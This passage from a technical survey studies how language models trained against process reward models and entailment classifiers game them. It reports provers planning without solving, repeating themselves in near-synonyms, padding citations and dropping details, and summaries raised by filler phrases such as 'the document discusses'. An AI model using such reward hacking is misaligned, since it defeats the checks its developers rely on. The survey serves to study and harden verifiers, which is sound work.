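In one example, a wrong solution has three planning steps followed by six calculation steps. The planning steps received rewards of 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99, and the calculation steps received 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32. Summing the rewards gives the wrong solution a high total of 2.54, and stopping after the planning would have given it 2.71. Under the minimum rule, each of the first seven steps gets −0.70 and the last two get 0. This removes the incentive to plan without solving, but it also penalizes the good steps that came before the worst one.

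With the sum, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks was about 30 percent, down from 39.5 percent before training. Training with the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps and reached 48.3 percent, the same as training with checked answers. (The paper gives 49.3, but its five benchmark scores average 48.3.) Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 percent, though nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark.

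PURE delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When the PRM was the only source of reward, the prover eventually learned to write nearly empty responses.

Another collapse showed how hard it is to penalize repetition. In a run that combined checked answers with double weight on the PRM's rewards, the prover began writing long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer, and training collapsed within five updates. Cheng and colleagues then tried withholding the correct-answer reward from solutions with repeated strings, but the prover learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms, which the check missed. Their PRM offered little protection, since it had scored 49.2 on PRMBench's redundancy test.

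### Citing more evidence

A prover can also pad its evidence. Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, trained a model that searches medical sources, answers a question and lists supporting claims, each citing some of the search results. A DeBERTa entailment classifier scores each claim by applying the maximum rule to the results that the claim cites. Chen and colleagues warn that the model could search widely and cite many results for each claim, so that at least one would seem to support it, but they don't report seeing this.

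Their remedy is a small penalty for each search. Without it, the share of fabricated claims (those with no citation or no support from their citations) rose only from 4.7 to 5.8 percent. The penalty also applies to searches rather than citations, so the model could cite everything it had found for every claim at no further penalty. A limit on citations per claim would address this more directly.

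The reward's minimum score for each claim had a larger effect. Every claim has to score above 0.7, or the model is penalized and gets no credit for a correct answer. Applying the threshold to the average score would be easier to exploit, because a fabricated claim could pass alongside well-supported ones. For example, claims scoring 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 average 0.74.

When the reward depended only on correct answers, 31.8 percent of claims were fabricated. The full reward cut this to 4.7 percent without lowering accuracy. GPT-5.5 judged which claims were fabricated, so the improvement doesn't just reflect the training classifier's errors.

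Once every claim passes 0.7, the reward rises with the average score, which could encourage the model to copy its evidence or make its claims vague. Chen and colleagues found little sign of either. Word overlap with the evidence rose only from 0.31 to 0.34 during reinforcement learning, and the model used slightly more specific medical terms per sentence than the one trained only on correct answers. These results are encouraging for training against an entailment classifier, but reporting evidence is usually easier than combining premises into a new conclusion.

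### Rewarding steps that bring the answer closer

The most direct remedy is to measure whether a step helps. Prasad, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *RECEVAL*, score each step for correctness, partly with an NLI model, and separately for informativeness. A step is informative if it makes the answer easier to predict. If $a$ is the answer that the chain reaches and $s_1,\dots,s_i$ are its steps, the information gain of step $i$ is

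$$\mathrm{gain}_i = \log p(a \mid s_1,\dots,s_i) - \log p(a \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

A fine-tuned T5-large model estimates the probabilities. If a step raises the answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the gain is log 2.5, or about 0.92. If the next step only repeats a premise, the probability should stay at 0.5, for a gain of 0. The chain's score is the lowest gain among its steps.

Prasad and colleagues inserted useless steps into chains from EntailmentBank and checked whether the score distinguished the altered chains from the clean ones. They measured this with Somers' D, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A value of 0.67 means the clean chain scores higher in about five of six pairs. ROSCOE is an earlier set of metrics that rely largely on text similarity.

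| Inserted step | ReCEval | Best ROSCOE metric |
|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase of an earlier step | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Irrelevant sentence | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Similarity is better at catching exact copies, while information gain is better at catching irrelevant sentences and slightly better at catching paraphrases. Using the scores to choose among 20 sampled solutions to grade-school mathematics problems also raised accuracy slightly, from 17.3 percent without selection to 19.6 percent with the correctness score and 20.5 percent with both.

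Good steps don't always bring the answer closer right away. Prasad and colleagues counted the chains in which every step had a positive gain, then repeated the count for runs of two or three consecutive steps.

| Chains (%) | Every step gains | Every two steps gain | Every three steps gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 72.7 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| With a repetition | 36.4 | 69.4 | 80.7 |
| With a paraphrase | 35.3 | 70.5 | 81.4 |
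| With an irrelevant sentence | 38.6 | 73.4 | 82.8 |

Requiring a gain at every step would reject over a quarter of human-written chains. Measuring the gain over three steps together avoids most of those rejections, but it also accepts more than 80 percent of the chains with a useless step.

Steps that become useful only later are most at risk. In the proof that planting trees prevents soil from washing away, "Soil washing away is a kind of erosion" may not help until another step connects trees with erosion. Late steps are also at risk, since they can add little once the answer is easy to guess.

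Information gain would also be risky as the only reward. A prover could state the answer in its first step, valid or not, and collect nearly all the gain there. And because the score uses the chain's own final answer, a step that correctly points away from a wrong answer would lose reward.

### Simpler checks and the valid steps they punish

Other remedies need no model of the final answer, but each one catches some valid steps.

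| Remedy | What it catches | Valid steps it would punish |
|---|---|---|
| Reject conclusions that one premise entails by itself | Copies, paraphrases and weakened claims | Rearranging an equation, or restating a fact in the words of the goal |
| Reward wording that the premises lack | Copies | Conclusions that have to reuse the premises' terms |
| Drop steps that the final conclusion doesn't depend on | Appended problems and irrelevant steps | Checking an answer or ruling out an alternative |
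| Charge for each step | Padding and needless splits | Steps in proofs that really are long |
| Limit the premises per step | Padded premise lists | Proofs by cases, or conclusions about every item on a list |
| Require the score to fall when any premise is removed | Irrelevant premises | Steps that state a premise readers already know |

The first remedy resembles a rule in RDTE, which doesn't pass a decomposition if only one of its premises contributes to the conclusion. A verifier can apply it by scoring the conclusion against each premise alone. But a classifier that relies on shared words may predict that one premise is enough when the conclusion needs two, and so penalize an ordinary deduction. A narrower version rejects a step only if the premise and conclusion entail each other. This keeps useful generalizations, but it also accepts weakened claims and still penalizes rearranged equations.

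Dalvi and colleagues suggested the second remedy, changing the training objective to encourage conclusions that each add something new. This change is risky without a strong check on validity, because the easiest way to add something new is to add something the premises don't support.

The third check takes almost no extra work for entailment trees. When its search ends, NLProofS keeps only the steps that lead to the final conclusion, which removes irrelevant branches. A step that only copies a premise can still remain if a later step cites the copy.

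When a step verifier is used as a reward, a reasonable starting point is to drop irrelevant branches, score the proof by its lowest-scoring remaining step, and limit each step to three or four premises. A per-step penalty is safer if it begins only above the length of the longest reference proofs, because penalizing every step would encourage the model to merge steps. It also helps to track the number of steps per proof and the share of conclusions that a single premise entails, without including either in the reward. In ScalePRM, the average number of steps rose with the training reward, so counting steps would have revealed the padding early.

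## Testing the verifier on scientific, technical and machine-written steps

A verifier that works well on sentences about tree roots and on photo captions may do much worse on a prover's steps about liver enzymes or circuit design. These steps differ from the NLI corpora in four ways.

| Change | In the NLI corpora | In the prover's steps | What shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Everyday scenes and general prose | Technical terms, abbreviations and measurements | The words, and often the kind of inference |
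| Length | Usually one short sentence on each side | Several longer sentences | The words, and the number of facts to combine |
| Author | Paid workers | A language model | The words |
| Source of errors | Workers wrote false or uncertain sentences on request | The prover makes its own mistakes | The kind of inference and the share of valid steps |

Technical subjects can require background knowledge and quantitative reasoning as well as a new vocabulary. In one medical example, a patient's oxygen level fell to 81–82 percent, and the hypothesis was that the patient had poor oxygen levels. The words are all familiar, but classifying the pair requires knowledge of what a normal level is. According to *Dissecting Clinical Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), 148 test items in NLI4CT, a set of statements about clinical trials, are labelled as requiring a comparison of quantities, and 95 as requiring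 the derivation of one. Inferences from photo captions rarely require either.

Errors written on request also differ from those that occur naturally. A worker asked for a false caption about running dogs can write that the dogs are on a couch. Jacovi and colleagues collected this argument from a language model: a black widow is a spider, peaches are a fruit, and thus a black widow would have use for peaches. The conclusion stays on topic and contradicts neither premise, but the premises don't support it.

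### Scientific and medical sentence pairs

SciTail pairs statements made from science exam questions with sentences from the web. *SciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2022) takes its pairs from computational linguistics papers, and *MSciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024) adds other areas of computer science. Both sentences in a SciNLI pair average about 26 words, while SNLI's premises average 14 and its hypotheses 8 (*A Multi-level Supervised Contrastive Learning Framework for Low-Resource Natural Language Inference*, 2022).

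Sadat and Caragea trained RoBERTa on each dataset and tested it on the others, with the labels reduced to "entailment" and "not entailment". The table gives macro-F1.

| Training data | MultiNLI | SciTail | SciNLI | MSciNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 91.3 | 78.2 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| The dataset it was tested on | 91.3 | 91.2 | 86.0 | 82.6 |

In-domain training adds 13 points on SciTail and 35 to 41 on the other two. Scientific language explains only part of the larger gaps, because "entailment" means something else in SciNLI. Its training labels come from linking phrases that authors put between two sentences, such as "in other words" for entailment and "therefore" for a separate label called reasoning. In the two-label test, reasoning pairs count as not entailed, so a classifier that accepts a sound "therefore" is marked wrong. Training a step verifier on these two labels would teach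 it to reject deductions.

Classifiers' scores drop much less on a new subject when the labels keep their meaning. *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference* (Shaik, Sadat and colleagues, 2025) applies the same four labels to 2,700 sentence pairs from psychology, engineering and public health. RoBERTa trained on one of the computer science sets lost about 2 to 3 points on the new subjects, and RoBERTa trained on both lost less than 1. The best fine-tuned classifier scored 78.2. GPT-4o scored 62.7 with one example per label, probably in part because four examples are too few to learn the labeling convention from.

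Shaik and colleagues conclude that their data has no hypothesis-only cues. That seems too strong, since RoBERTa scored 54.6 when given only the second sentence, and guessing among four balanced labels would score about 25.

The standard dataset for medicine is MedNLI. Romanov and Shivade (2018), in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, built it by having four clinicians follow SNLI's procedure with sentences from patient records. One of their networks scored 73.5 percent after training on MedNLI, but only 49.3 percent after training on SNLI alone. Training on general data before medical data added at most 2.4 points. *Surf at MEDIQA 2019* (2019) also got its best result from that order, using a BERT model pretrained on biomedical text.

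Large language models with no medical examples now do better on MedNLI than those networks did with thousands. In *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-5-mini scored 88.4 percent in English and GPT-4.1 scored 88.0. In *HealMed* (2026), the open model Gemma-3-27B scored 88.7 percent in English but 57.3 in Zulu, so a large enough change in the words can still lower scores sharply.

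Off-the-shelf NLI classifiers perform worse than recent language models at verifying scientific claims. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) tested one classifier on 2,035 scientific claims with three possible labels. Its macro-F1 was 0.32, compared with 0.79 for Qwen3 8B. Its accuracy was 37 percent, while always answering "not enough evidence" would have scored 50 percent. Combining its output with the verdicts of three language models made all three 4 to 5 points worse.

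Training in the right field doesn't always solve the problem. *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026) reports that every "not enough information" example in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, has an empty evidence field. A biomedical classifier trained on SciFact scored 0.3 out of 100 on that label when tested on HealthVer, a set of health claims. It had probably learned to check whether there was any evidence instead of reading it. A step verifier could learn the same shortcut if most of the invalid steps in its training data had no premises.

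Variety in the training data helps small models most. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) had language models write 685,000 pairs in 38 kinds of text, from recipes to legal documents. Training classifiers on these pairs instead of MultiNLI raised the average area under the curve on 11 unseen factual-consistency datasets from 63.5 to 72.1 for a 60-million-parameter model and from 82.8 to 85.8 for an 11-billion-parameter model.

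### REVEAL: human labels for machine-written steps

REVEAL, the dataset that Jacovi and colleagues used to compare an NLI classifier with prompted models, comes much closer to testing reasoning steps than the sentence pairs from papers and patient records do. Its main part has 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers that three language models gave to 704 questions. The questions cover sports, everyday knowledge, facts that take several steps to work out, and rough estimates, such as how much water a school uses in a week.

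Annotators first marked whether each step was relevant and whether it stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. Annotators judged facts and inferences in separate tasks. For facts, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs per step. For inferences, they assumed that all the stated facts were true.

The answers had factual problems more often than logical ones. In 77.3 percent of them, at least one step lacked full support from the evidence, while 18.5 percent had an invalid inference.

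Each step took 5 to 10 minutes to label, and five people labeled it. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha for inferences was only 0.46. Jacovi and colleagues set aside the 18 percent of answers that had a step on which no three annotators agreed. Of the disputed inferences, 42 percent involved a calculation or unit conversion and 31 percent had an unclear reference.

The NLI classifier, a version of T5, did best at checking evidence but worst at judging inferences, even though its training data included SciTail. The F1 scores for valid and invalid inferences show how the verifiers failed.

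| Verifier | F1, valid inferences | F1, invalid inferences |
|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on NLI data | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| GPT-3 | 86.7 | 32.2 |
| Flan-PaLM (540B) | 90.2 | 47.1 |
| PaLM 2 | 90.3 | 64.9 |

T5 accepted only about 40 to 43 percent of the valid inferences, a figure calculated from its scores. GPT-3 scored much higher, at 86.7, but a verifier that accepted every inference would score 88.9 if 80 percent of them are valid.

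The same calculation can't show how many invalid inferences T5 accepted, because the paper gives the valid share as 80, 85 or 87.5 percent in different places. A valid share of 80 percent implies that T5 accepted about 25 percent of the invalid inferences, while 85 percent implies that it accepted almost none. A test of a verifier should report the false-accept rate directly.

None of the models reached a macro-F1 of 65 when classifying steps as facts, inferences or both. A system that used one of them to send facts to one checker and inferences to another would therefore send many steps to the wrong checker.

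### Newer models on a similar test

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) is a more recent test, with 2,044 steps that ten models wrote and people labeled. Some steps answer questions about several Wikipedia passages, and most errors there involve misused evidence. Others answer exam questions in logic, where nearly all the errors are bad inferences. A step passes if the passage supports it or if it follows from the passage. The table averages the F1 scores for each kind of question.

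| Verifier | Evidence questions | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on similar steps | 77.3 | 65.1 |

Fine-tuning brought the small model close to the large ones on evidence, but it still trailed them by 10 to 18 points on logic. Small verifiers still have the weakness that REVEAL exposed.

All these scores understate performance on ordinary steps, because Pham and colleagues chose answers on which three language-model judges disagreed. Adding a list of common error types to the prompt raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 68.8 to 77.5.

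### How the share of valid steps changes precision

About a third of the pairs in SNLI and MultiNLI are entailments, but the share of valid steps varies much more from prover to prover. In GRACE, 24 percent of steps by the three strongest open models failed, compared with 58 percent by GPT-4o-mini. In RDTE, which used a stricter standard, 73 percent of steps failed.

A verifier's precision depends on this mix. If $v$ is the share of valid steps, $a$ the share of valid steps that the verifier accepts, and $f$ its false-accept rate, then

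$$\text{precision} = \frac{va}{va + (1-v)f}.$$

Suppose a verifier always accepts 90 percent of valid steps and 5 percent of invalid ones. Here is what happens to 1,000 steps from four sources:

| Source | Valid steps | Valid and accepted | Invalid and accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong open models in GRACE | 762 | 686 | 12 | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini in GRACE | 419 | 377 | 29 | 93% |
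| RDTE | 270 | 243 | 37 | 87% |
| An invented, very hard topic | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. Its precision on one prover is therefore a poor guide to its precision on another, and precision can rise during training just because the prover writes more valid steps. The false-accept rate doesn't depend on the share of valid steps, but it does vary with the kind of error. A verifier that rejects 95 percent of the mistakes people write on request may reject a much smaller share of the mistakes a prover makes.

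### Building a local test set

The most reliable remedy is to test the verifier on steps from the prover that will train against it:

1. Sample proofs from the prover on the topics it will be trained on, and pick one step at random from each. Several steps from one proof tend to share the same mistake.
2. Have two people label each step without seeing the verifier's score or whether the final answer was right. They should assume that the cited premises are true, and a third person should settle disagreements.
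3. Record the domain and the type of step, such as applying a rule, comparing quantities or explaining a cause. For invalid steps, record the error as well. GRACE's categories for logic questions are a good start: reversing a rule, misreading the argument, breaking a stated condition and claiming more than the premises support.
4. Set the threshold on one part of the sample and measure false accepts on the rest.
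5. Report false accepts for each domain and step type, along with the number of invalid steps behind each figure.

For the fourth step, suppose the first part has 200 invalid steps and the tolerable false-accept rate is 5 percent. Ten invalid steps may pass, so the threshold goes just above the eleventh-highest score. Measuring the false-accept rate on the same 200 steps would give too low a figure, since the threshold was chosen to fit them.

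The measurement needs more steps than one might expect. To estimate a false-accept rate $f$ to within a margin $m$ with 95 percent confidence, the number of invalid steps is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 f(1-f)}{m^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} \approx 457.$$

If 20 percent of the prover's steps are invalid, the annotators have to label about 2,285 steps to find that many. At REVEAL's pace of 5 to 10 minutes per step, two annotators would need 380 to 760 hours in total. If the share of invalid steps were the same as in RDTE, about 630 steps would be enough.

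A language model can reduce the work by flagging suspicious steps for people to label first. But the sample must also include unflagged steps, or the test will cover only errors that the language model can detect. The calculation then has to weight each step to account for how likely it was to be chosen.

Labeling mistakes can easily inflate a 5 percent false-accept rate. Suppose a tenth of the steps labeled invalid are really valid, and the verifier accepts 90 percent of valid steps and 5 percent of invalid ones. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 90 = 13.5 percent. It is worth having a new annotator recheck the invalid labels, including those on steps the verifier rejected, because rechecking only the apparent false accepts would bias the measured rate downward.

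An acceptable overall rate of accepting invalid steps can also hide a high rate for one type of step. If the verifier accepts 12 of 400 invalid steps about causes and 11 of 57 about quantities, it accepts 23 of 457 overall, or 5 percent. The rate for quantities is 19 percent, and although the sample is small, the true rate is probably between 11 and 31 percent. A prover can choose which type of step to write, so the threshold should be strict enough for the worst type, or each type should have its own threshold.

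## What happened when summarizers were trained against entailment checkers

Summarization is the closest precedent for training a prover against an entailment classifier. The source document is the premise and the summary is the conclusion. Researchers have trained summarizers on a classifier's score, then had people check whether the summaries improved.

The main difference is that a summary restates its premise, while a proof step infers something new. A claim in a summary that appears nowhere in the document is probably an error. But in the soil example, neither premise contains the conclusion that planting trees decreases soil erosion, and the step would be trivial if one did. A checker that mostly flags new content could therefore do fairly well on summaries, but as a step verifier it would reject real inferences and accept copied premises.

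### Checkers for summaries

The first results were poor. Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, had a summarizer produce up to 100 candidates for each news article and kept the one with the highest entailment score. They scored each candidate by applying the maximum rule to each of its sentences and averaging the results. In a sample of 100 articles, the number of incorrect summaries rose from 26 to 29. Reranking fixed 11 summaries and introduced errors in 14, so the increase could be chance.

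That test used ESIM, a network older than BERT. BERT did better on 107 validation articles with both correct and incorrect candidates, cutting the share of incorrect first choices from 42.1 to 28.0 percent. Words shared between an article and a candidate could still mislead it. One article described a home that was built for a former prime minister and had opened for inspection. A candidate sentence said that the home "was built for inspection". Every word in that sentence came from the article, and all five classifiers that Falke and colleagues tried gave it an entailment probability of at least 96 percent.

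In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued that classifiers trained on single sentences perform poorly on whole documents. In their example, a classifier gave a three-sentence summary a score of 0.91, although the document didn't support its last sentence. When they scored each summary sentence against each document sentence, the best scores for the three were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04.

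The simpler version of SummaC averages these best scores, as Falke and colleagues did. A second version, SummaC-Conv, also uses the lower scores, so that one mistaken high score matters less. SummaC-Conv reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4 percent on six datasets, compared with 61.3 percent for a RoBERTa classifier that read whole documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so random guessing scores 50 percent.

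Better training data can provide much of the same benefit as splitting. With the simpler version, comparing sentence pairs raised the score of a classifier trained on MultiNLI from 56.4 to 70.3. A classifier also trained on the fact-checking dataset VitaminC scored 72.1 with or without splitting. This is encouraging for step verifiers, which have to read several premises together. Laban and colleagues note that comparing pairs can also fail when a summary sentence merges facts from several places.

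Newer checkers usually train on examples of supported and unsupported claims. The standard test is now LLM-AggreFact, which has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that "decision models", which answer closed questions with a probability instead of text, held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in November 2026. The best had a balanced accuracy of 79.45, about the same as the 79.51 of Hobbs and Hinson's own system, which combines three models.

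Two of those three models, used alone, accepted about 89 percent of supported claims but caught only about 67 percent of unsupported ones. If a generator were trained against either model, about a third of its unsupported claims would pass at the start. Some of these apparent errors may be labeling mistakes. *FaithLens* (2025) cites an audit that found 6.6 percent of examples mislabeled and 9.1 percent ambiguous across LLM-AggreFact and a second benchmark.

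The leading systems score about 89 to 92 on the part of LLM-AggreFact that comes from REVEAL. *HalluGuard* (2025) explains that the labels in this part record whether a Wikipedia passage supports a sentence. The scores therefore don't show whether the systems can verify reasoning, which requires judging whether one statement follows from earlier ones.

### Training on the classifier's score

In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained summarizers on XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC articles. XSum treats each article's opening sentence as a summary of the rest. The opening often includes facts that the rest lacks, and earlier work found that only about 20 percent of these summaries follow from their articles. A model trained to imitate them therefore learns to add unsupported details.

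The reward came from T5-XXL, a classifier with 11 billion parameters. It had trained on Adversarial NLI, whose examples people wrote to fool earlier classifiers. It read the whole article as the premise and the whole summary, usually one sentence, as the hypothesis. Let $p_E(x,y)$ be its probability that article $x$ entails summary $y$, $\pi$ the summarizer in training and $\pi_0$ the model it started from. Added up over the words of a summary, the reward is

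$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p_E(x,y) - \alpha \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the model's summaries, this is the usual KL-penalized reward with $\beta = \alpha/(1-\alpha)$. Roit and colleagues trained one model with $\alpha = 0.2$ ($\beta = 0.25$) and another with $\alpha = 0.1$ ($\beta \approx 0.11$). The second model also sampled more varied summaries during training.

Using the logarithm of the probability penalizes clear rejections heavily. Raising $p_E$ from 0.01 to 0.5 adds 3.9 to the logarithm, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 adds only 0.6, so there is little left to gain once a summary passes comfortably.

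Three people rated each of 100 test summaries from each model, answering "no" if a summary deviated even slightly from its article. The ratings have a margin of error of about 5 points. The other rows in the table cover the full test set.

| Measure | Before training | $\alpha=0.2$ | $\alpha=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the classifier (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Attributable to the article, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
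| Covers the important points, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Concise, according to people (%) | 35.0 | 45.3 | 61.0 |
| Score on a separate question-answering metric | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Average length in words | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

The summaries did improve, since the share that people could attribute to the article doubled and a metric not used in training also rose. Loosening the KL penalty raised both the human ratings and the classifier's score, so neither model had reached the point where more optimization does harm.

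Roit and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a summarizer only on the 60 percent of XSum's summaries that the classifier accepted. People judged 31.3 percent of that model's summaries attributable, only slightly more than the 27.3 percent for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning with the same classifier raised this share much more.

But training didn't close the gap between the classifier and the human raters, which was 36.6 points before and 38.1 after. The gap was already large because the classifier was lenient and the raters were strict. The classifier accepted 60 percent of XSum's own training summaries, while people found only 23.6 percent of a test sample attributable.

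The false-accept rate can rise even when the gap stays steady. Before training, 72.7 percent of summaries were unattributable, and the classifier must have passed at least about half of them (36.6 / 72.7). Afterwards, 43.4 percent were unattributable, and it must have passed at least 88 percent of them (38.1 / 43.4). These figures are rough because people rated only a sample, but a rise makes sense because training removed many of the errors that the classifier could detect and left those that it couldn't.

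Precision moved the other way. At most 43 percent of the accepted summaries were attributable before training, and at most 60 percent afterwards.

### What changed in the summaries

To see how summaries gained the classifier's approval, Roit and colleagues followed 200 articles through training with $\alpha = 0.2$. They selected 60 examples in which the verdict had changed between two saved versions of the model, usually from "not entailed" to "entailed". The main event and the people in it mostly stayed the same. Some summaries changed in more than one way:

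- 27 dropped a detail, such as a place, a time or a reason.
- 16 changed what the summary claimed had happened.
- 13 replaced a detail with something more general, as when astronauts who had "landed in Florida" became astronauts who had "returned to Earth".
- 8 replaced a person, thing or other detail with a different one.

In one example, the summarizer dropped "on suspicion of manslaughter" from a sentence about two people arrested after a boy's death at a water park. It also changed the boy's age from three to four. Dropping a detail is often a good way to correct a summary, but it also raises the classifier's score when the detail is correct and the classifier rates it as poorly supported.

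Roit and colleagues examined the errors left after training with $\alpha = 0.1$. By majority vote, people had found 39 of the 100 summaries unattributable. In 28 of them the problem was a small addition, such as a name, number, place or job title, and the classifier had passed most of these. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish ambassador. They say he was an ambassador, and suggest that the classifier may have relied on its own knowledge instead of the article. This looks like the attestation bias that McKenna and colleagues found in language models.

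The smallest summarizer, T5-Base (220 million parameters), exploited the reward more crudely, by shortening its summaries to half the length of the reference summaries. Under the same settings, summary lengths changed only slightly for models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can score well on the classifier and still write a proper summary, and that the larger starting model used in the KL penalty is better at detecting degenerate summaries. Lowering the sampling temperature avoided the collapse in a T5-Base model, whose summaries kept most of their length (17.7 words, down from 20.5).

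A larger generator may be less likely to collapse in an obvious way but better at finding additions that sound plausible, so these results don't mean that it is safer in general.

### Raising the score without changing the facts

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested how far factuality scores depend on surface features. They trained a small network to predict human labels without access to the texts, using only features such as word overlap, the share of new words, and how much shorter the summary was than its source. On datasets it hadn't trained on, the network did about as well as SummaC-Conv and two other metrics, and better than them on summaries of dialogue. It did worse than GPT-4 and two specialized checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck.

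A second network used the same features to predict each metric's own scores, with moderate to strong correlations. This doesn't prove that the metrics use those features, since accurate summaries may tend to share more words with their sources. Ramprasad and Wallace therefore edited the summaries. SummaC-Conv's scores rose little or not at all when people corrected a factual error, but rose considerably when GPT-4 added an irrelevant sentence from the source and left the error in place. Adding the sentence also raised the scores from most of the other metrics.

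They also looked for phrases that would raise scores without adding any facts. They listed word pairs that were unusually common in the highest-scoring summaries and chose phrases such as "the document discusses". With SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a fourth metric, UniEval, this phrase alone scored on average over 0.2 points higher than real summaries. Adding a fixed phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors.

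The table shows some of the most striking examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked by hand.

| Checker | Added text | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | "The summary entails the information the document discusses" | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| AlignScore | The same sentence | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| MiniCheck | "The document discusses" | 0.005 | 0.49 |

Nobody trained a summarizer to write these phrases, and a KL penalty would discourage such odd endings. But Ramprasad and Wallace found them with little more than a list of scored summaries, and reinforcement learning gives a generator far more feedback than that, so it might find them too. The same test would be easy to run on a step verifier by adding "This follows from the premises" to invalid conclusions.

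GPT-4 was more resistant to the added phrases. But in a later version of the paper, Ramprasad and Wallace report that GPT models often relied on prior knowledge to evaluate a summary when the source contradicted that knowledge.

### Training against newer checkers

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make the reward harder to exploit. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) combines SummaC-Conv with a metric that measures how similar the summary's sentences are to the source's. A summarizer wrote two similar summaries of each document. Ye and colleagues kept a pair only if both metrics preferred the same summary, which removed 27 to 37 percent of the pairs. They then trained the summarizer to make the preferred summary more likely.

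The table shows their results on XSum. Training did not use AlignScore. The last column shows how often GPT-4o-mini judged the new summaries better overall than the originals.

| Summarizer | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | New summary preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART (0.4 billion parameters) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 51.4 |
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 44.2 |
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 42.0 |
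| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (7 billion) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 39.0 |

The two models that already scored above 80 gained little in factuality, and GPT-4o-mini usually chose their old summaries over the new ones. Ye and colleagues found that the new summaries reduced the risk of errors by leaving out details, as many of Roit and colleagues' summaries had. Ye and colleagues did no human evaluation, and AlignScore could share weaknesses with the metrics used for training, so BART's large gain is less certain than the gain that Roit and colleagues' raters confirmed.

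Requiring the two metrics to agree helped in most cases. With pairs of summaries from the same search, BART reached 79.7 using SummaC-Conv alone and 86.6 using both metrics and the filter. In early experiments, Ye and colleagues used the scores directly as rewards, and the summarizers often lost their original abilities unless both the summarizer and the checker were large.

Other researchers have trained models to answer open questions, with a checker that compares each claim with web search results. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that rewarding the factuality score alone may produce answers that are less detailed or relevant. Its reward therefore adds terms for detail and relevance. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the checker finds support for $S$ of them, the factuality term is

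$$\frac{S}{1+T}.$$

Even this term depends on length. An answer with 9 supported claims out of 10 gets 0.82, while one with 18 out of 20 gets 0.86, although the share of supported claims is the same. Adding a true claim can raise this part of the reward even if the claim is irrelevant.

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained a model with this reward and found such filler in 36 percent of its biographies, which they describe as reward hacking. But the share was 36 to 46 percent for all the methods that gave long answers, so this model was at the bottom of the range. The reward does rise with filler, but the training doesn't seem to have caused the filler.

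Amatya and colleagues compared five factuality methods on the same 8-billion-parameter model, and none improved substantially on the untrained model. Their training runs were smaller than the original ones (about a tenth as long for the reward above), so longer training might have worked better or revealed more exploitation.

The share of supported claims is a poor measure by itself. One of the five methods, whose reward came from short reference answers, had the highest share on the biography task, but its biographies shrank to an average of 0.6 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model.

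*Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes another current reward, which depends on whether an answer contradicts the documents a search finds. This reward may be enough to discourage false statements, but checking only for contradictions is too weak a test for a step verifier.

### From summaries to proof steps

Each way of satisfying a summary checker has a close equivalent in a proof. The table uses the same two premises as before, about tree roots and planting trees.

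| Change to a summary | Equivalent conclusion | Problem for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping a detail | Planting trees may affect soil erosion | The conclusion follows but may be too weak for the next step |
| Adding a true detail that the source lacks | Planting trees decreases soil erosion and cools the air | Later steps can use a claim that nothing has established |
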